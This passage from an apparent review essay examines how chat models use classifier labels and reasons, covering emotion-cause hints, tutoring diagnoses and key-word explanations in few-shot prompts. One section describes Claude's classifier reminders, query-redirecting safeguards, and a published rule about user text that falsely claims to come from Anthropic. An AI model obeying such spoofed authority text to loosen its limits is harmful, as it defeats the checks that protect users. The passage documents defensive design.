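| GPT-3.5, adversarial sentence pairs | 54.69 | 30.78 | 47.44 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, sentence pairs in Urdu | 51.18 | 63.57 | 57.90 | 0.54 |

The Quora result is probably the most important one in the SuperContext paper, but it is easy to miss because the main table averages it with the Twitter result under MRPC. The classifier was trained on news sentences to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it did little better than chance on Quora's questions. ChatGPT was right about 70 per cent of the time on its own, but only 55 per cent when it was shown the classifier's label and confidence. It moved almost as far towards the bad classifier on Quora as towards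 the good one on Twitter, which suggests that it couldn't tell the good classifier from the bad one.

The classifier's confidence scores didn't prevent this. A classifier can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar text, and most of the labels across Yang and colleagues' tests had a confidence above 0.9.

The adversarial sentence pairs come from ANLI, a test whose items people wrote to fool language models, including RoBERTa in the later rounds. With three possible answers, RoBERTa's score of 30.78 is slightly worse than guessing. Its labels lowered GPT-3.5's score by about seven points. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that SuperICL inherits its classifier's weaknesses.

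GPT-3.5 overrode RoBERTa's labels much more often here than ChatGPT overrode the labels it was given on Quora. To score 47.44, GPT-3.5 must have overridden at least 17 per cent of them, compared with 0.22 per cent on MNLI. It wasn't copying blindly, even though the examples in its prompt came from MNLI, where RoBERTa is usually right. RoBERTa's confidence may have been lower on these items, or its mistakes may have been easier to see. The GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT experiments also used different models, prompts and tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

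The chat models were not necessarily being irrational. Someone who gets a label from a specialist, with a confidence of 0.95 attached, has good reason to defer to it, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the Quora labels came from a classifier working outside its area. The practical problem is the same whether or not the models were irrational, because the developer who writes the prompt may not know that the classifier is outside its area.

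The models in these studies are now old. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT date from 2022 and 2023, and Yang and colleagues left models such as GPT-4 and Claude for others to test. Current models would probably beat RoBERTa on many of these tasks without help. Xu and colleagues found that the benefit of combining models shrank to half a point or less when they replaced RoBERTa with a stronger classifier, which they attributed to the smaller gap between the two models. If the chat model is now better than the classifier, a label helps less on tasks like these, and cases like the Quora questions become more common. But a stronger model may also be better at noticing a bad label, and we can't tell from the 2023 results which effect is larger.

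### Reminders from classifiers in Claude

Some assistants in everyday use also receive text when a message triggers a classifier. Anthropic mentions this practice in the system prompts it publishes for its Claude apps, and notes that updates to these prompts don't apply to the Claude API.

The five dated versions in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) show when the practice entered that model's prompt. The 15 October 2025 version mentions reminders only for long conversations. The 19 November 2025 version adds that Anthropic may send Claude reminders or warnings when a message "has triggered a classifier" or meets some other condition. It lists several kinds, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and an "ip" reminder, which presumably concerns intellectual property. The 9 November 2026 version still contains the passage.

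The system prompts for other models contain much the same text. It appears in the 24 November 2025 prompt, reproduced in English on Anthropic's Spanish page *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). A shorter wording was in use by July 2026 and also appears in the September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Anthropic gives Claude fairly little guidance on what to do with the reminders. It tells Claude to follow the long-conversation reminder where relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The published prompts contain no similar instruction for the other kinds, so it's unclear from them whether Claude may set aside a warning that seems mistaken.

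They do say that Anthropic will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. Since users can add text that falsely claims to come from Anthropic, Claude should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message that pushes it that way. A genuine reminder can therefore make Claude more careful but not less, so a classifier's false alarm should lead at worst to an unhelpful answer.

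In the experiments' terms, a reminder could be close to a bare label, or it could be a detailed instruction with reasons. The published prompts name the reminders without quoting them, and may not include everything Claude reads. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, asked Claude about its instructions and concluded that crucial portions of the system prompt remain unpublished.

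For its most capable public models, Anthropic can take the stronger measure of sending the query to a different model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompt in English, tells Opus 5 that a safeguard may have redirected the user's query to it from a Fable model. The page quotes an Anthropic statement that these safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The passage doesn't tell Opus 5 whether the current query was redirected or what triggered the safeguard.

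The prompts contain no comparable figures on how often a reminder changes Claude's answer, how often the classifier behind it is wrong, or whether Claude overrides a mistaken reminder more readily than ChatGPT overrode a mistaken label in 2023.

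## What do reasons add when the model writes a reply?

A chat model that has to classify a text can copy the classifier's label. It can't use the label as its answer when it has to write a reply, so labels and reasons can only affect what the reply talks about and how it sounds. Yang and colleagues (the team that worked on empathetic replies, not the SuperContext team) came closest to a controlled test of these effects in an experiment published in February 2024, which gave ChatGPT a label, a reason, both or neither. Shen's restaurant comparison had no condition with a reason but no label.

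### A shortlist and a cause word

The test used EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of short conversations in which one person describes an experience and another responds. Each is labelled with one of 32 emotions, some of them similar, such as "sad" and "sentimental". Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier on these conversations. Its top prediction was right only 42 per cent of the time, but its top twenty included the right emotion 97 per cent of the time.

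They therefore gave ChatGPT the twenty most likely emotions and told it to consider those before the other twelve. This is a much weaker hint than the single labels in the 2023 experiments, since it does little more than give twelve emotions lower priority.

The reason was the word with the highest attention weight, which Yang and colleagues treat as the cause of the emotion (a doubtful step). However, their published algorithm pools the top words from all the test conversations and looks for any of them in the current one, rather than supplying one word per conversation. Words that are rarer and more emotional than the pool's average go into a high-weight list, and the others go into a low-weight list. The prompt instructs ChatGPT to attend to both lists and the connections between them. If the program ran as written, ChatGPT sometimes received a word that the classifier had singled out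 only in another conversation.

ChatGPT then named the emotion and wrote its reply in one go. Its accuracy at naming the emotion was as follows:

| What ChatGPT received | Emotion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No context | 37.90 |
| Cause word only | 38.66 |
| Shortlist only | 45.44 |
| Shortlist and cause word | 45.63 |
| *Classifier alone, for comparison* | 42.02 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the shortlist. The cause word added 0.76 points by itself and 0.19 on top of the shortlist. The usual test set has about 2,500 conversations, so chance could easily account for differences of that size. ChatGPT's accuracy slipped as it was given more cause words, to 38.32 with five, 38.17 with ten and 37.84 with fifteen, the last slightly below the score with no context. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the extra words.

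With the shortlist, ChatGPT also beat the classifier by more than three points, whereas with the single labels in SuperContext it scored about the same as the classifier. A shortlist leaves the final choice to the chat model, which may be a better way to combine the two. But if the prompt listed the emotions in order of probability, ChatGPT could have relied on the order. Weaker models did less well. Mistral, a small open model, rose from 26.77 to 31.36 with a shortlist of three, still far below the classifier's score.

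### GPT-4's verdicts on the replies

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of replies for 100 conversations. The table gives wins and losses for the replies written with both the shortlist and the cause word. The remaining pairs were ties.

| Compared with | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 86–1 | 44–0 | 32–0 |
| Shortlist only | 77–7 | 74–0 | 65–0 |
| Cause word only | 89–3 | 68–2 | 39–0 |

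Adding the reason to the shortlist hardly changed how often ChatGPT recognised the emotion, but GPT-4 chose the replies written with the reason over those written with the shortlist alone in about three-quarters of the pairs. If that is right, the cause word influenced the reply directly, presumably by making part of the message more prominent.

However, the verdicts are not very consistent. The full prompt won 44 pairs on relevance against no context, but 74 against the shortlist alone and 68 against the cause word alone. If each part helped a little, the replies with no context should have been the easiest to beat. Taken literally, the figures suggest that adding either part alone made ChatGPT's replies less relevant than adding nothing. It seems more likely that GPT-4 declared ties more readily in some comparisons than in others.

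The fluency result is strange too. ChatGPT was already fluent, and it's hard to see why a highlighted word would improve its English in 65 conversations out of 100. GPT-4 may have formed one overall preference and applied it to all three questions, a known risk of using a model as a judge. People can judge such qualities separately. *EmoStance* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the emotional stance of replies, reports that human judges in 800 blind comparisons saw clear gains in how specifically the replies used the conversation, but no clear gain in emotional fit or naturalness.

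Yang and colleagues attribute the gain in empathy mainly to the shortlist and the gain in relevance mainly to the cause word, but they never compared ChatGPT given only one of these with ChatGPT given no context. They did make that comparison for the shortlist on two weaker models, which got no cause words because Yang and colleagues thought the words too noisy for them. With the shortlist, Mistral's replies won 51–23 on relevance and 48–40 on empathy. ChatGLM3, another small open model, won 54–16 on relevance and 63–22 on empathy. So relevance improved in both models without cause words, and in Mistral it improved more clearly than empathy did.

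### Two pairs of replies

Yang and colleagues print two examples, and only one of them fits their account well. In that one, the speaker had saved enough money to cover a family emergency, feels great about having prepared, and will get the money back. With no context, ChatGPT said it was glad that everything had worked out and that the speaker could help the family. With both additions, it mentioned being prepared, being reimbursed and having a "financial cushion". The two replies are about equally warm, but the second is more specific and closer to what the speaker is proud of. The human listener in the dataset also praised the speaker for helping out, much as ChatGPT did with no context.

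In the other example, the speaker always feels sad when thinking about their father, who died a few years ago. Both replies begin with the same sentence of condolence and call the sadness normal. The reply with the additions then offers to listen if the speaker needs to talk. Yang and colleagues attribute this offer to the cause words "passed away". The offer makes the reply warmer, but it would suit almost any sad message. Only the reply with no context refers to "losing a loved one" and to feeling sad "years later". Here the reasons may have changed the tone, but if anything they made the reply less specific.

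ChatGPT has changed a great deal since early 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of this four-way test on a current model.

### Why name the cause of an emotion?

The idea of looking for cause words comes from Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes*. They contrast weak empathy, such as asking "Are you OK?", with a question about the person's headache, so specificity is part of what they mean by empathy. If someone says happily that a friend gave them a gift on their last vacation, the reply should ask about the gift or the friend, because asking about the vacation would sound as if you hadn't been listening.

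Kim and colleagues didn't rely on a prompt to make a dialogue model focus on the right words. They changed the probabilities from which it chose each word of its reply:

$$S_1(u_t\mid c,u_{<t})\;\propto\;L_0(c\mid u_{\le t})^{\alpha}\;S_0(u_t\mid c,u_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the speaker's message, $u_t$ is the next word of the reply, and $u_{<t}$ is the words before it. $S_0$ is the probability the dialogue model would ordinarily assign to the next word. $L_0$ measures how well the reply so far, including that word, fits the real message compared with altered copies in which other words replace the cause words. $\alpha$ controls how much $L_0$ counts.

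For instance, one altered copy of "I was sick from the flu" is "I was laughing from the relief". A reply like "I see" suits both messages, so $L_0$ gives it no advantage. "Feel better soon" suits only the original message, so it becomes more likely. People rated the resulting replies as more empathetic and preferred them in direct comparisons. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities. Putting a cause word in the prompt doesn't require this access, but it also doesn't guarantee that the chat model will use the word.

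The wording of the reason also seems to matter. In *Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, to write down the speaker's emotion and its cause before replying. They tried five ways of combining the emotion and cause, and people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5.

| What the model wrote before replying | Emotion accuracy (%) | Empathy |
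|---|---|---|
| He feels [emotion] because he says [cause] | 52.73 | 4.51 |
| He feels [emotion] upon saying [cause] | 51.55 | 4.32 |
| He says [cause] and he feels [emotion] | 51.48 | 4.27 |
| [Cause] makes him feel [emotion] | 50.43 | 4.13 |
| Emotion: [emotion] Cause: [cause] | 49.61 | 4.02 |

A causal word like "because" may help, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but "makes him feel" is just as causal and came second to last. The comparison doesn't test whether adding a cause to an emotion improves a reply, because every version includes both. It suggests that the same information can have quite different effects depending on how it is worded, at least in a small model trained on that wording.

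Chen and colleagues' test on ChatGPT addresses the question a little more directly. They added guesses about the speaker's wants, needs and feelings to the prompt, generated by a commonsense model called COMET. Guesses based on the last line of the conversation raised ChatGPT's rating for informativeness from 4.01 to 4.16, and guesses based on the passage that caused the emotion raised it to 4.43. Empathy rose less, from 4.12 to 4.15 and 4.27. One speaker had burned their hair with a hair dryer and was embarrassed to go out. Without the guesses, ChatGPT replied that accidents happen to everyone. With the cause-based guesses, it mentioned the hair dryer and said that the hair would grow back. Knowing the cause helped here because it led to better background information, which was also included in the prompt.

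### Labels compared with instructions

A label might also work as an implied instruction about tone. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in spoken conversation. Its system recognises the speaker's emotion and uses fixed rules to choose a response strategy, such as trying to calm someone who is angry or afraid, or acknowledging the feelings of someone who is sad. The emotion and the chosen strategy are then both included in the prompt to an audio-language model, which can process speech directly.

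Jin and colleagues ran an ablation on one such model, Audio Flamingo 3, using acted dialogues (IEMOCAP) and scenes from the sitcom *Friends* (MELD). The higher the score below, the more closely the emotional words in a reply match those in a reference reply written to be empathetic.

| What the model received | Acted dialogues | *Friends* |
|---|---|---|
| A general request for empathy | −0.0224 | 0.0003 |
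| The emotion, but no rules | −0.0225 | −0.0005 |
| The rules, but no emotion | 0.0011 | 0.0254 |
| Both | 0.0122 | 0.0312 |

The emotion label alone had almost no effect. The rules helped, and the label became useful once it had a rule to select. Replacing the predicted emotions with the true ones made no real difference on *Friends* (0.0314) and lowered the score on the acted dialogues (0.0070), so mistakes in the labels weren't limiting the system's performance. The score is only a rough guide, since it agreed with people's preferences about three-quarters of the time and another language model wrote the reference replies. The two other automatic measures in the ablation show much the same pattern.

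A bare label such as "influential negative review" may therefore not be enough to guide a chat model's reply, and a developer who wants an apology may do better to ask for one. An ablation in *CARE* (2025), where a model writes out its own analysis before offering emotional support, weakly supports this. Removing the plan for supporting the person lowered similarity to the reference replies from 16.75 to 15.89, slightly more than removing the emotion did (to 16.06). Neither study gave a model the reasons for an emotion label, so they can't show whether reasons would have made the label more useful.

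### Feedback for students

Teaching may be a better place to look for an effect of reasons, because a useful reply depends on what the student got wrong. Chat models seem to use a friendly tone without being told to. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared feedback from language models and university instructors, and found that the models' tone stayed positive however weak the answer was. On the weakest answers, instructors identified a misconception in 31.5 per cent of their comments, while the models did so in only 5 to 7 per cent. A diagnosis could therefore improve the models' replies much more than a hint about tone.

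*illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that most resembles the label-plus-reasons condition. A neural network predicts from five weeks of activity whether a student will pass an online course, using 45 measures such as how regularly the student works. LIME or one of two related methods then identifies the measures behind the prediction. A prompt gives GPT-4o or another chat model the prediction, the scores, the student's own figures and a description of the course. The prompt also includes instructions based on a theory of what makes a good explanation, such as to focus on recent and unusual behaviour that the student can control. A second prompt turns the analysis into short, practical feedback.

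In a study, 114 university students preferred this feedback to the baseline 89.52 per cent of the time. But they chose from sets of four, three of which came from the new system. If the figure is the share of sets in which one of those three was chosen, picking at random would have given 75 per cent, so the preference is real but weaker than the figure suggests.

More importantly, the baseline was the explanation method's own output, shown as a chart with a brief text. The comparison didn't include feedback written from the prediction alone, or feedback written by a chat model that had only the student's figures. The study therefore shows that students prefer readable advice to charts of LIME scores, but it doesn't show whether the scores improved the advice. The reported gains in student performance, of 13.5 to 20.7 per cent, don't show this either. Swamy and colleagues produced them by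 raising the relevant measures in the data and rerunning a similar predictor, not by measuring improvement in real students.

### Tutors that know about the mistake

Two experiments on mathematics tutoring have better controls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, worked with experienced teachers on 700 real tutoring conversations with young children. For each mistake, the teachers chose a type of error (a guess or a careless slip, say), a strategy and an intention. GPT-4 then wrote replies with the teachers' choices, its own choices, random choices or none. Human raters gave these average scores:

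| Choices in GPT-4's prompt | Care | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| The teachers' | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4's own | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Random | −0.13 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 did as well with its own choices as with the teachers', so it didn't need labels from an outside source. Most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing an approach before replying. GPT-3.5, however, did better with the teachers' choices and worse with its own. Random choices made GPT-4's replies much less caring than they were with no choices at all. Since each choice combined a label with instructions, it's unclear whether the wrong label or the bad instructions caused this. For example, telling a tutor to correct a minor slip when the child is completely lost involves both.

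Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, come closer to separating a label from a reason. They gave GPT-3.5 either no extra context, one of Wang and colleagues' error types, or a written description of the exact mistake. The descriptions came from a language model. Teachers then judged the replies to 40 conversations:

| What GPT-3.5 received | Points out the root cause | Factually correct | Gives a usable next step |
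|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Type of error | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Description of the error | 23 | 25 | 18 |

The label didn't help GPT-3.5 find the mistake, but the description nearly doubled the number of replies that identified it. This is probably the best evidence that a reason can make a reply more specific, though it is far from conclusive. The teachers often disagreed (their agreement scores were between 0.13 and 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and GPT-3.5 received the description instead of the label, not both together.

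Above all, a description of a mistake is a very different kind of reason from a list of key words. GPT-3.5 was bad at finding errors, and the description identified the error for it. Shen's key words only pointed to parts of a review that ChatGPT could already read. The tutoring result is therefore a reason to write better explanations, but it doesn't show that LIME's words would have a similar effect.

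Wrong descriptions did little harm to GPT-3.5's replies. The published percentages imply that 16 of the 40 descriptions were wrong, and that 8 of the replies based on them still pointed out the root cause, compared with 15 of the 24 based on correct descriptions. The gap was much wider when Llama 3, a larger open model from Meta, played the tutor. It pointed out the root cause in 5 of 12 replies based on wrong descriptions and 23 of 28 based on correct ones. Some of that gap may be due to problem length, since Llama 3's descriptions were more often wrong on longer problems, which are also harder to tutor. Daheim and colleagues also counted generic descriptions as wrong, and these are less likely to mislead than false ones.

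### Does the diagnosis help the student?

A more specific reply isn't necessarily more effective. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MisconceptDialogue* with five small open models as tutors and GPT-5-mini as a simulated student with a particular misconception. After five turns of tutoring, the student tried a new problem. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers.

| What the tutor received | Student succeeded (%) |
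|---|---|
| No extra context | 78.5 |
| Notice of an error | 77.9 |
| Notice and the correct misconception | 76.6 |
| Notice and a wrong misconception | 80.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and two other judges also scored the tutors with the wrong diagnosis slightly higher than those with the right one. The design could have missed a benefit of around five points, but a large benefit looks unlikely. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered with almost any sensible tutoring, although it rarely succeeded without any (6.6 per cent). The wrong misconceptions were also of the same broad type as the right ones, so the wrong advice may have differed little from the right advice. Lee and colleagues compared the students' results rather than the wording of the replies, so the tutors could have written quite different replies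 that led to similar results.

Lee and colleagues then put the diagnosis first in the prompt and told the tutor to address it directly. Students succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time with the right diagnosis and 82.1 per cent with the wrong one, but with Llama-3.1-8B as the tutor, the rates were 88.7 and 74.5 per cent. That gap is hard to dismiss, even though it is the largest of five, so some models may use a diagnosis if the prompt explicitly tells them to. The study also tried two stronger tutors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but didn't test how they respond to wrong diagnoses.

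## Do reasons help the model reach the right answer?

Researchers have tested reasons on questions with known answers since at least 2022. In most of these tests, unlike in Shen's prompt, the reasons accompany the solved examples in a few-shot prompt and support answers that the researchers know to be correct. The new question comes with neither a label nor reasons. The tests therefore show whether a chat model learns more from examples with explanations than from examples without them. They don't directly test the related question of whether it can use a classifier's explanation of a new message.

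### Reading reasons and writing them

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four language models on three kinds of question. The first kind was about short invented stories. For example, in a story where Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, the answer to "Who hangs out with a student?" is Mary, and the reason is those two facts. The second kind was factual questions with misleading paragraphs added. The third came from e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

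When the examples contained reasons, the model had to write a reason of its own as well, either before its answer or after it. The order matters because a reason written after the answer comes too late to affect it. Any change in accuracy must then come from reading the reasons in the examples. These are the results (per cent correct) for the two strongest models, both from OpenAI:

| Model and task | Examples without reasons | Reason, then answer | Answer, then reason |
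|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, invented stories | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT, factual questions | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, invented stories | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| text-davinci-002, factual questions | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002, e-SNLI | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Text-davinci-002 gained 8.7 points on average when it wrote the reason before its answer and 3.0 when it wrote the reason after, with nearly all of the smaller gain coming from the invented stories. So this model seems to have gained mostly by working through the question before answering, and only a little from the reasons in its examples. The other three models didn't gain reliably in either order, and InstructGPT lost 15 points on e-SNLI when it gave its reason first. Ye and Durrett could not say why text-davinci-002 was different, because OpenAI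 had not published enough about it.

This also complicates the later experiments, in which the model generally has to write a reason whenever the examples contain reasons. Their results therefore mix the effect of reading reasons with the effect of writing them.

### Key words from a small model

Krishna and colleagues reported much larger gains in May 2023 with a method they named AMPLIFY. It replaces human-written reasons with key words from a small model, and has four steps:

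1. Choose a small model whose attributions are cheap to compute. The main experiments used GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, trained further on the task.
2. Find questions that the chat model gets wrong, and rank them by how badly the small model gets them wrong too.
3. For each chosen question, score every word by how much it supports the true answer, and keep the top five.
4. Put each question, its key words and its correct answer into the prompt, followed by the new question.

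The ranking in the second step uses a "misclassification confidence score":

$$\text{MCS}(x)=p_{\text{wrong}}(x)-p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ is the probability that the small model gives to its own wrong answer to question $x$, and $p_{\text{true}}(x)$ is the probability it gives to the true answer. If these are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is 0.85. The questions with high scores are those on which the small model was most confidently wrong.

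This means the key words don't explain the model's prediction, though they might be sensible. The model rejected the true answer, and the key words are the parts of the question that counted most in favour of that answer. It is like taking a review that the restaurant's classifier confidently labelled "not influential" and listing the words that counted most towards "influential".

The tests covered seven tasks, including spotting sarcasm, judging what caused an event and detecting translation errors. The table gives average accuracy, with several ways of choosing the examples:

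| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Examples with step-by-step reasons written by people | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Key words, examples chosen at random | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Key words, examples with the most faithful key words | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Key words, examples with the lowest MCS | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Key words, examples with the highest MCS (AMPLIFY) | 67.2 | 72.7 |

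AMPLIFY raised GPT-3.5's average by almost 12 points, but adding key words to randomly chosen examples raised it by only 1.2. Most of the gain therefore depended on which examples the prompt contained. The main comparison lacks the natural control, the same chosen examples without key words, so it's hard to say how much the key words contributed.

It is also odd that the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples both beat the random ones by so much. If all three sets came from the chat model's mistakes, the random set should have performed in between. Perhaps the random examples came from all the questions, including ones the chat model had answered correctly. In that case, much of the benefit may have come from showing the model the kind of questions it got wrong, along with the right answers.

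Some of the most impressive results also come from tests with very few questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on Snarks, the sarcasm task, rose from 75.0 to 91.6 per cent. All the published Snarks scores are multiples of one thirty-sixth, so the test probably had 36 questions, and GPT-3.5 got six more of them right. By the same reasoning, the causal task probably had 38 questions. Krishna and colleagues report that rewording the key-word sentence to suit that task raised GPT-3's accuracy from 60.5 to 63.1 per cent, which would be one more correct answer.

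### Do the key words have to be the right ones?

*Self-AMPLIFY*, from February 2024, describes a version without the small model, in which a language model of about seven billion parameters explains its own answers. It also directly tests whether the content of the key words matters, by having Mistral-7B answer questions from five datasets in ten runs. Average accuracy was 57.5 per cent with key words from SHAP, 57.7 per cent with key words from another attribution method called DeepLift, 57.6 per cent with words Mistral named when asked which ones mattered, and 54.6 per cent with random key words.

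The right words improved results by about three points more than random words did, regardless of how the experimenters found them. On most individual datasets, the gap was no larger than the variation between runs.

The same paper includes an accidental test of useless reasons. For comparison, the experimenters ran the original AMPLIFY with BERT as the small model. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, BERT was right only 20.9 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Its key words nevertheless raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another small language model, from 56.3 to 68.0 per cent with one set of examples and from 53.3 to 61.3 per cent with another. Mistral gained three percentage points with one set and nothing with the other.

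These are single runs, so the exact figures don't mean much. But a classifier that cannot do the task is unlikely to pick out the words that matter for it. Zephyr may have benefited just from having to name a few words of the question before choosing an answer.

Explanations in prose worked better than key words. Across the ten single runs on Mistral, accuracy averaged 53.5 per cent without reasons, 61.1 with DeepLift's key words and 65.4 with short step-by-step explanations that Mistral wrote after seeing the correct answers. On the smaller Gemma-2B, none of these additions helped much.

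### Which reasons help, and on which questions?

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much broader comparison. The study tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B) on six datasets. Every prompt contained six solved examples, drawn from questions the tested model had got wrong. The reasons were written in prose by people (where the dataset included human-written reasons), by the tested model itself, or by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. In every case, the writer had the correct answer.

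The datasets included Snarks, causal judgment and e-SNLI, along with ECQA (common-sense questions with human explanations), Boolean logic (such as working out whether "not True and True" is true) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models:

| Task | No reasons | Model's own | People's | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
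| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Snarks | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Reasons from another model produced very large gains on Boolean logic and Snarks, and small ones on causal judgment and GSM8K. On ECQA, the best source of reasons added less than a point. On e-SNLI, even human reasons made almost no difference, and o3-mini's reasons lowered the average by more than 11 points.

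The two big gains have a likely explanation that has little to do with learning from the examples. Dhaini and colleagues also told the models to think step by step, with no examples at all. This raised accuracy from 51.6 to 80.6 per cent on Boolean logic and from 56.6 to 75.2 on Snarks, but slightly lowered it on ECQA and e-SNLI. Reasons in the examples thus helped most on two tasks where writing out the working helped a great deal anyway. They seem to act partly as an implied instruction to explain before answering, in the same way that a label might act as an implied instruction to apologise. (GSM8K fits less neatly. Step-by-step prompting helped enormously there, but so did plain examples.)

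If that is right, the benefit should be smaller for the leading models of 2026, which usually reason at some length before they answer. Dhaini and colleagues say they did not set out to test frontier models, so their results don't settle this.

The average result on e-SNLI was poor, but reasons did not hurt every model. With o3-mini's reasons, GPT-4o-mini improved from 82.3 to 85.2 per cent, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 73.5 to 43.5. With differently chosen examples, o3-mini's reasons gave averages of about 70 to 72 per cent, so the 60.8 average may be partly due to an unlucky choice of examples. The instructions for writing the reasons may also have contributed. For e-SNLI, they asked for one sentence connecting the two statements, with no hint of the label, and a reason is less useful when it doesn't indicate which conclusion it supports.

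### Reasons from the wrong question

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasons mattered by keeping the examples and their answers but giving each example a reason written for a different question in the same dataset. Compared with matching reasons, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points for the models' own reasons, 5.2 for people's, 6.4 for o3-mini's and 10.2 for GPT-4o-mini's. Using reasons from another dataset lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

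So the models did respond to the content of the reasons. But these losses are measured against scores with matched reasons, and a developer would also want to know whether mismatched reasons are worse than none. Subtracting the published losses from the matched scores gives the scores with mismatched reasons, which can be compared with the scores without reasons. The examples here are a different selection from those in the previous table, so the scores without swapping differ slightly from the ones there.

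| Task | No reasons | o3-mini's, matched | o3-mini's, swapped | GPT-4o-mini's, matched | GPT-4o-mini's, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 72.1 | 59.3 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| Snarks | 61.4 | 81.6 | 75.5 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Boolean logic | 73.2 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causal judgment | 62.6 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 68.1 |

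On Snarks, swapped reasons kept more than two-thirds of the gain from adding reasons, whichever model had written them. On Boolean logic, they kept about 60 per cent of the gain with o3-mini's reasons but less than a tenth with GPT-4o-mini's. Even reasons from the wrong dataset helped on these tasks. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent when explanations of sarcasm were attached to the Boolean examples, and was around 70 per cent when explanations of Boolean expressions were attached to the sarcasm examples. An explanation of why a sentence is sarcastic can't help a model evaluate "not True and True", so the gain in these cases must have come from the format.

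One of the published prompts makes this more plausible. All six of its Boolean examples have explanations that belong to other expressions. In one example, the explanation concludes that the expression is true, but the example then gives the answer as false. GPT-4o-mini still explained the new expression correctly and gave the right answer.

On the other four tasks, by contrast, matched reasons gave almost no gain over bare examples, and on GSM8K and ECQA they did some harm with this selection. Swapped reasons were worse than no reasons on all four, by as much as 16 points on ECQA and e-SNLI. The content of the reasons clearly mattered, but mostly because bad content did harm. A developer who adds unreliable reasons to a task like this would risk a substantial loss for a very small possible gain.

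When the examples had no reasons, the models did not have to explain their answers, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the format's effect comes from the instruction to explain. Testing a prompt with that instruction and examples without reasons would show this.

### More faithful reasons were hardly better

Keeping only faithful reasons is one way to try to avoid bad ones, but Dhaini and colleagues found only a tiny benefit. Krishna and colleagues found that AMPLIFY did worse when they chose examples this way than when they chose them by misclassification score.

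Two automatic measures scored how faithful the models' own explanations were. The first averages three checks, including whether an explanation contains enough information to answer questions based on it. The second edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, then checks whether the model switches to that answer. Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations, rather than choosing at random, raised accuracy by 1.0 point with the first measure and 0.9 with the second.

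Choosing the least faithful explanations lowered accuracy by 3.5 points using the first measure of faithfulness and by 4.1 using the second. The 4.1-point drop is weak evidence that faithfulness matters, because it comes from GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the other five tasks, the explanations that scored lowest on the second measure gave a higher average accuracy (73.7 per cent) than those that scored highest (72.0) or a random choice (70.9).

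The measures may not be very good. They gave conflicting results on whether an explanation was faithful in 50.4 per cent of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. It is also unclear what faithfulness could mean here, because the model had got these questions wrong and its explanations supported the correct answers, not the ones it had given.

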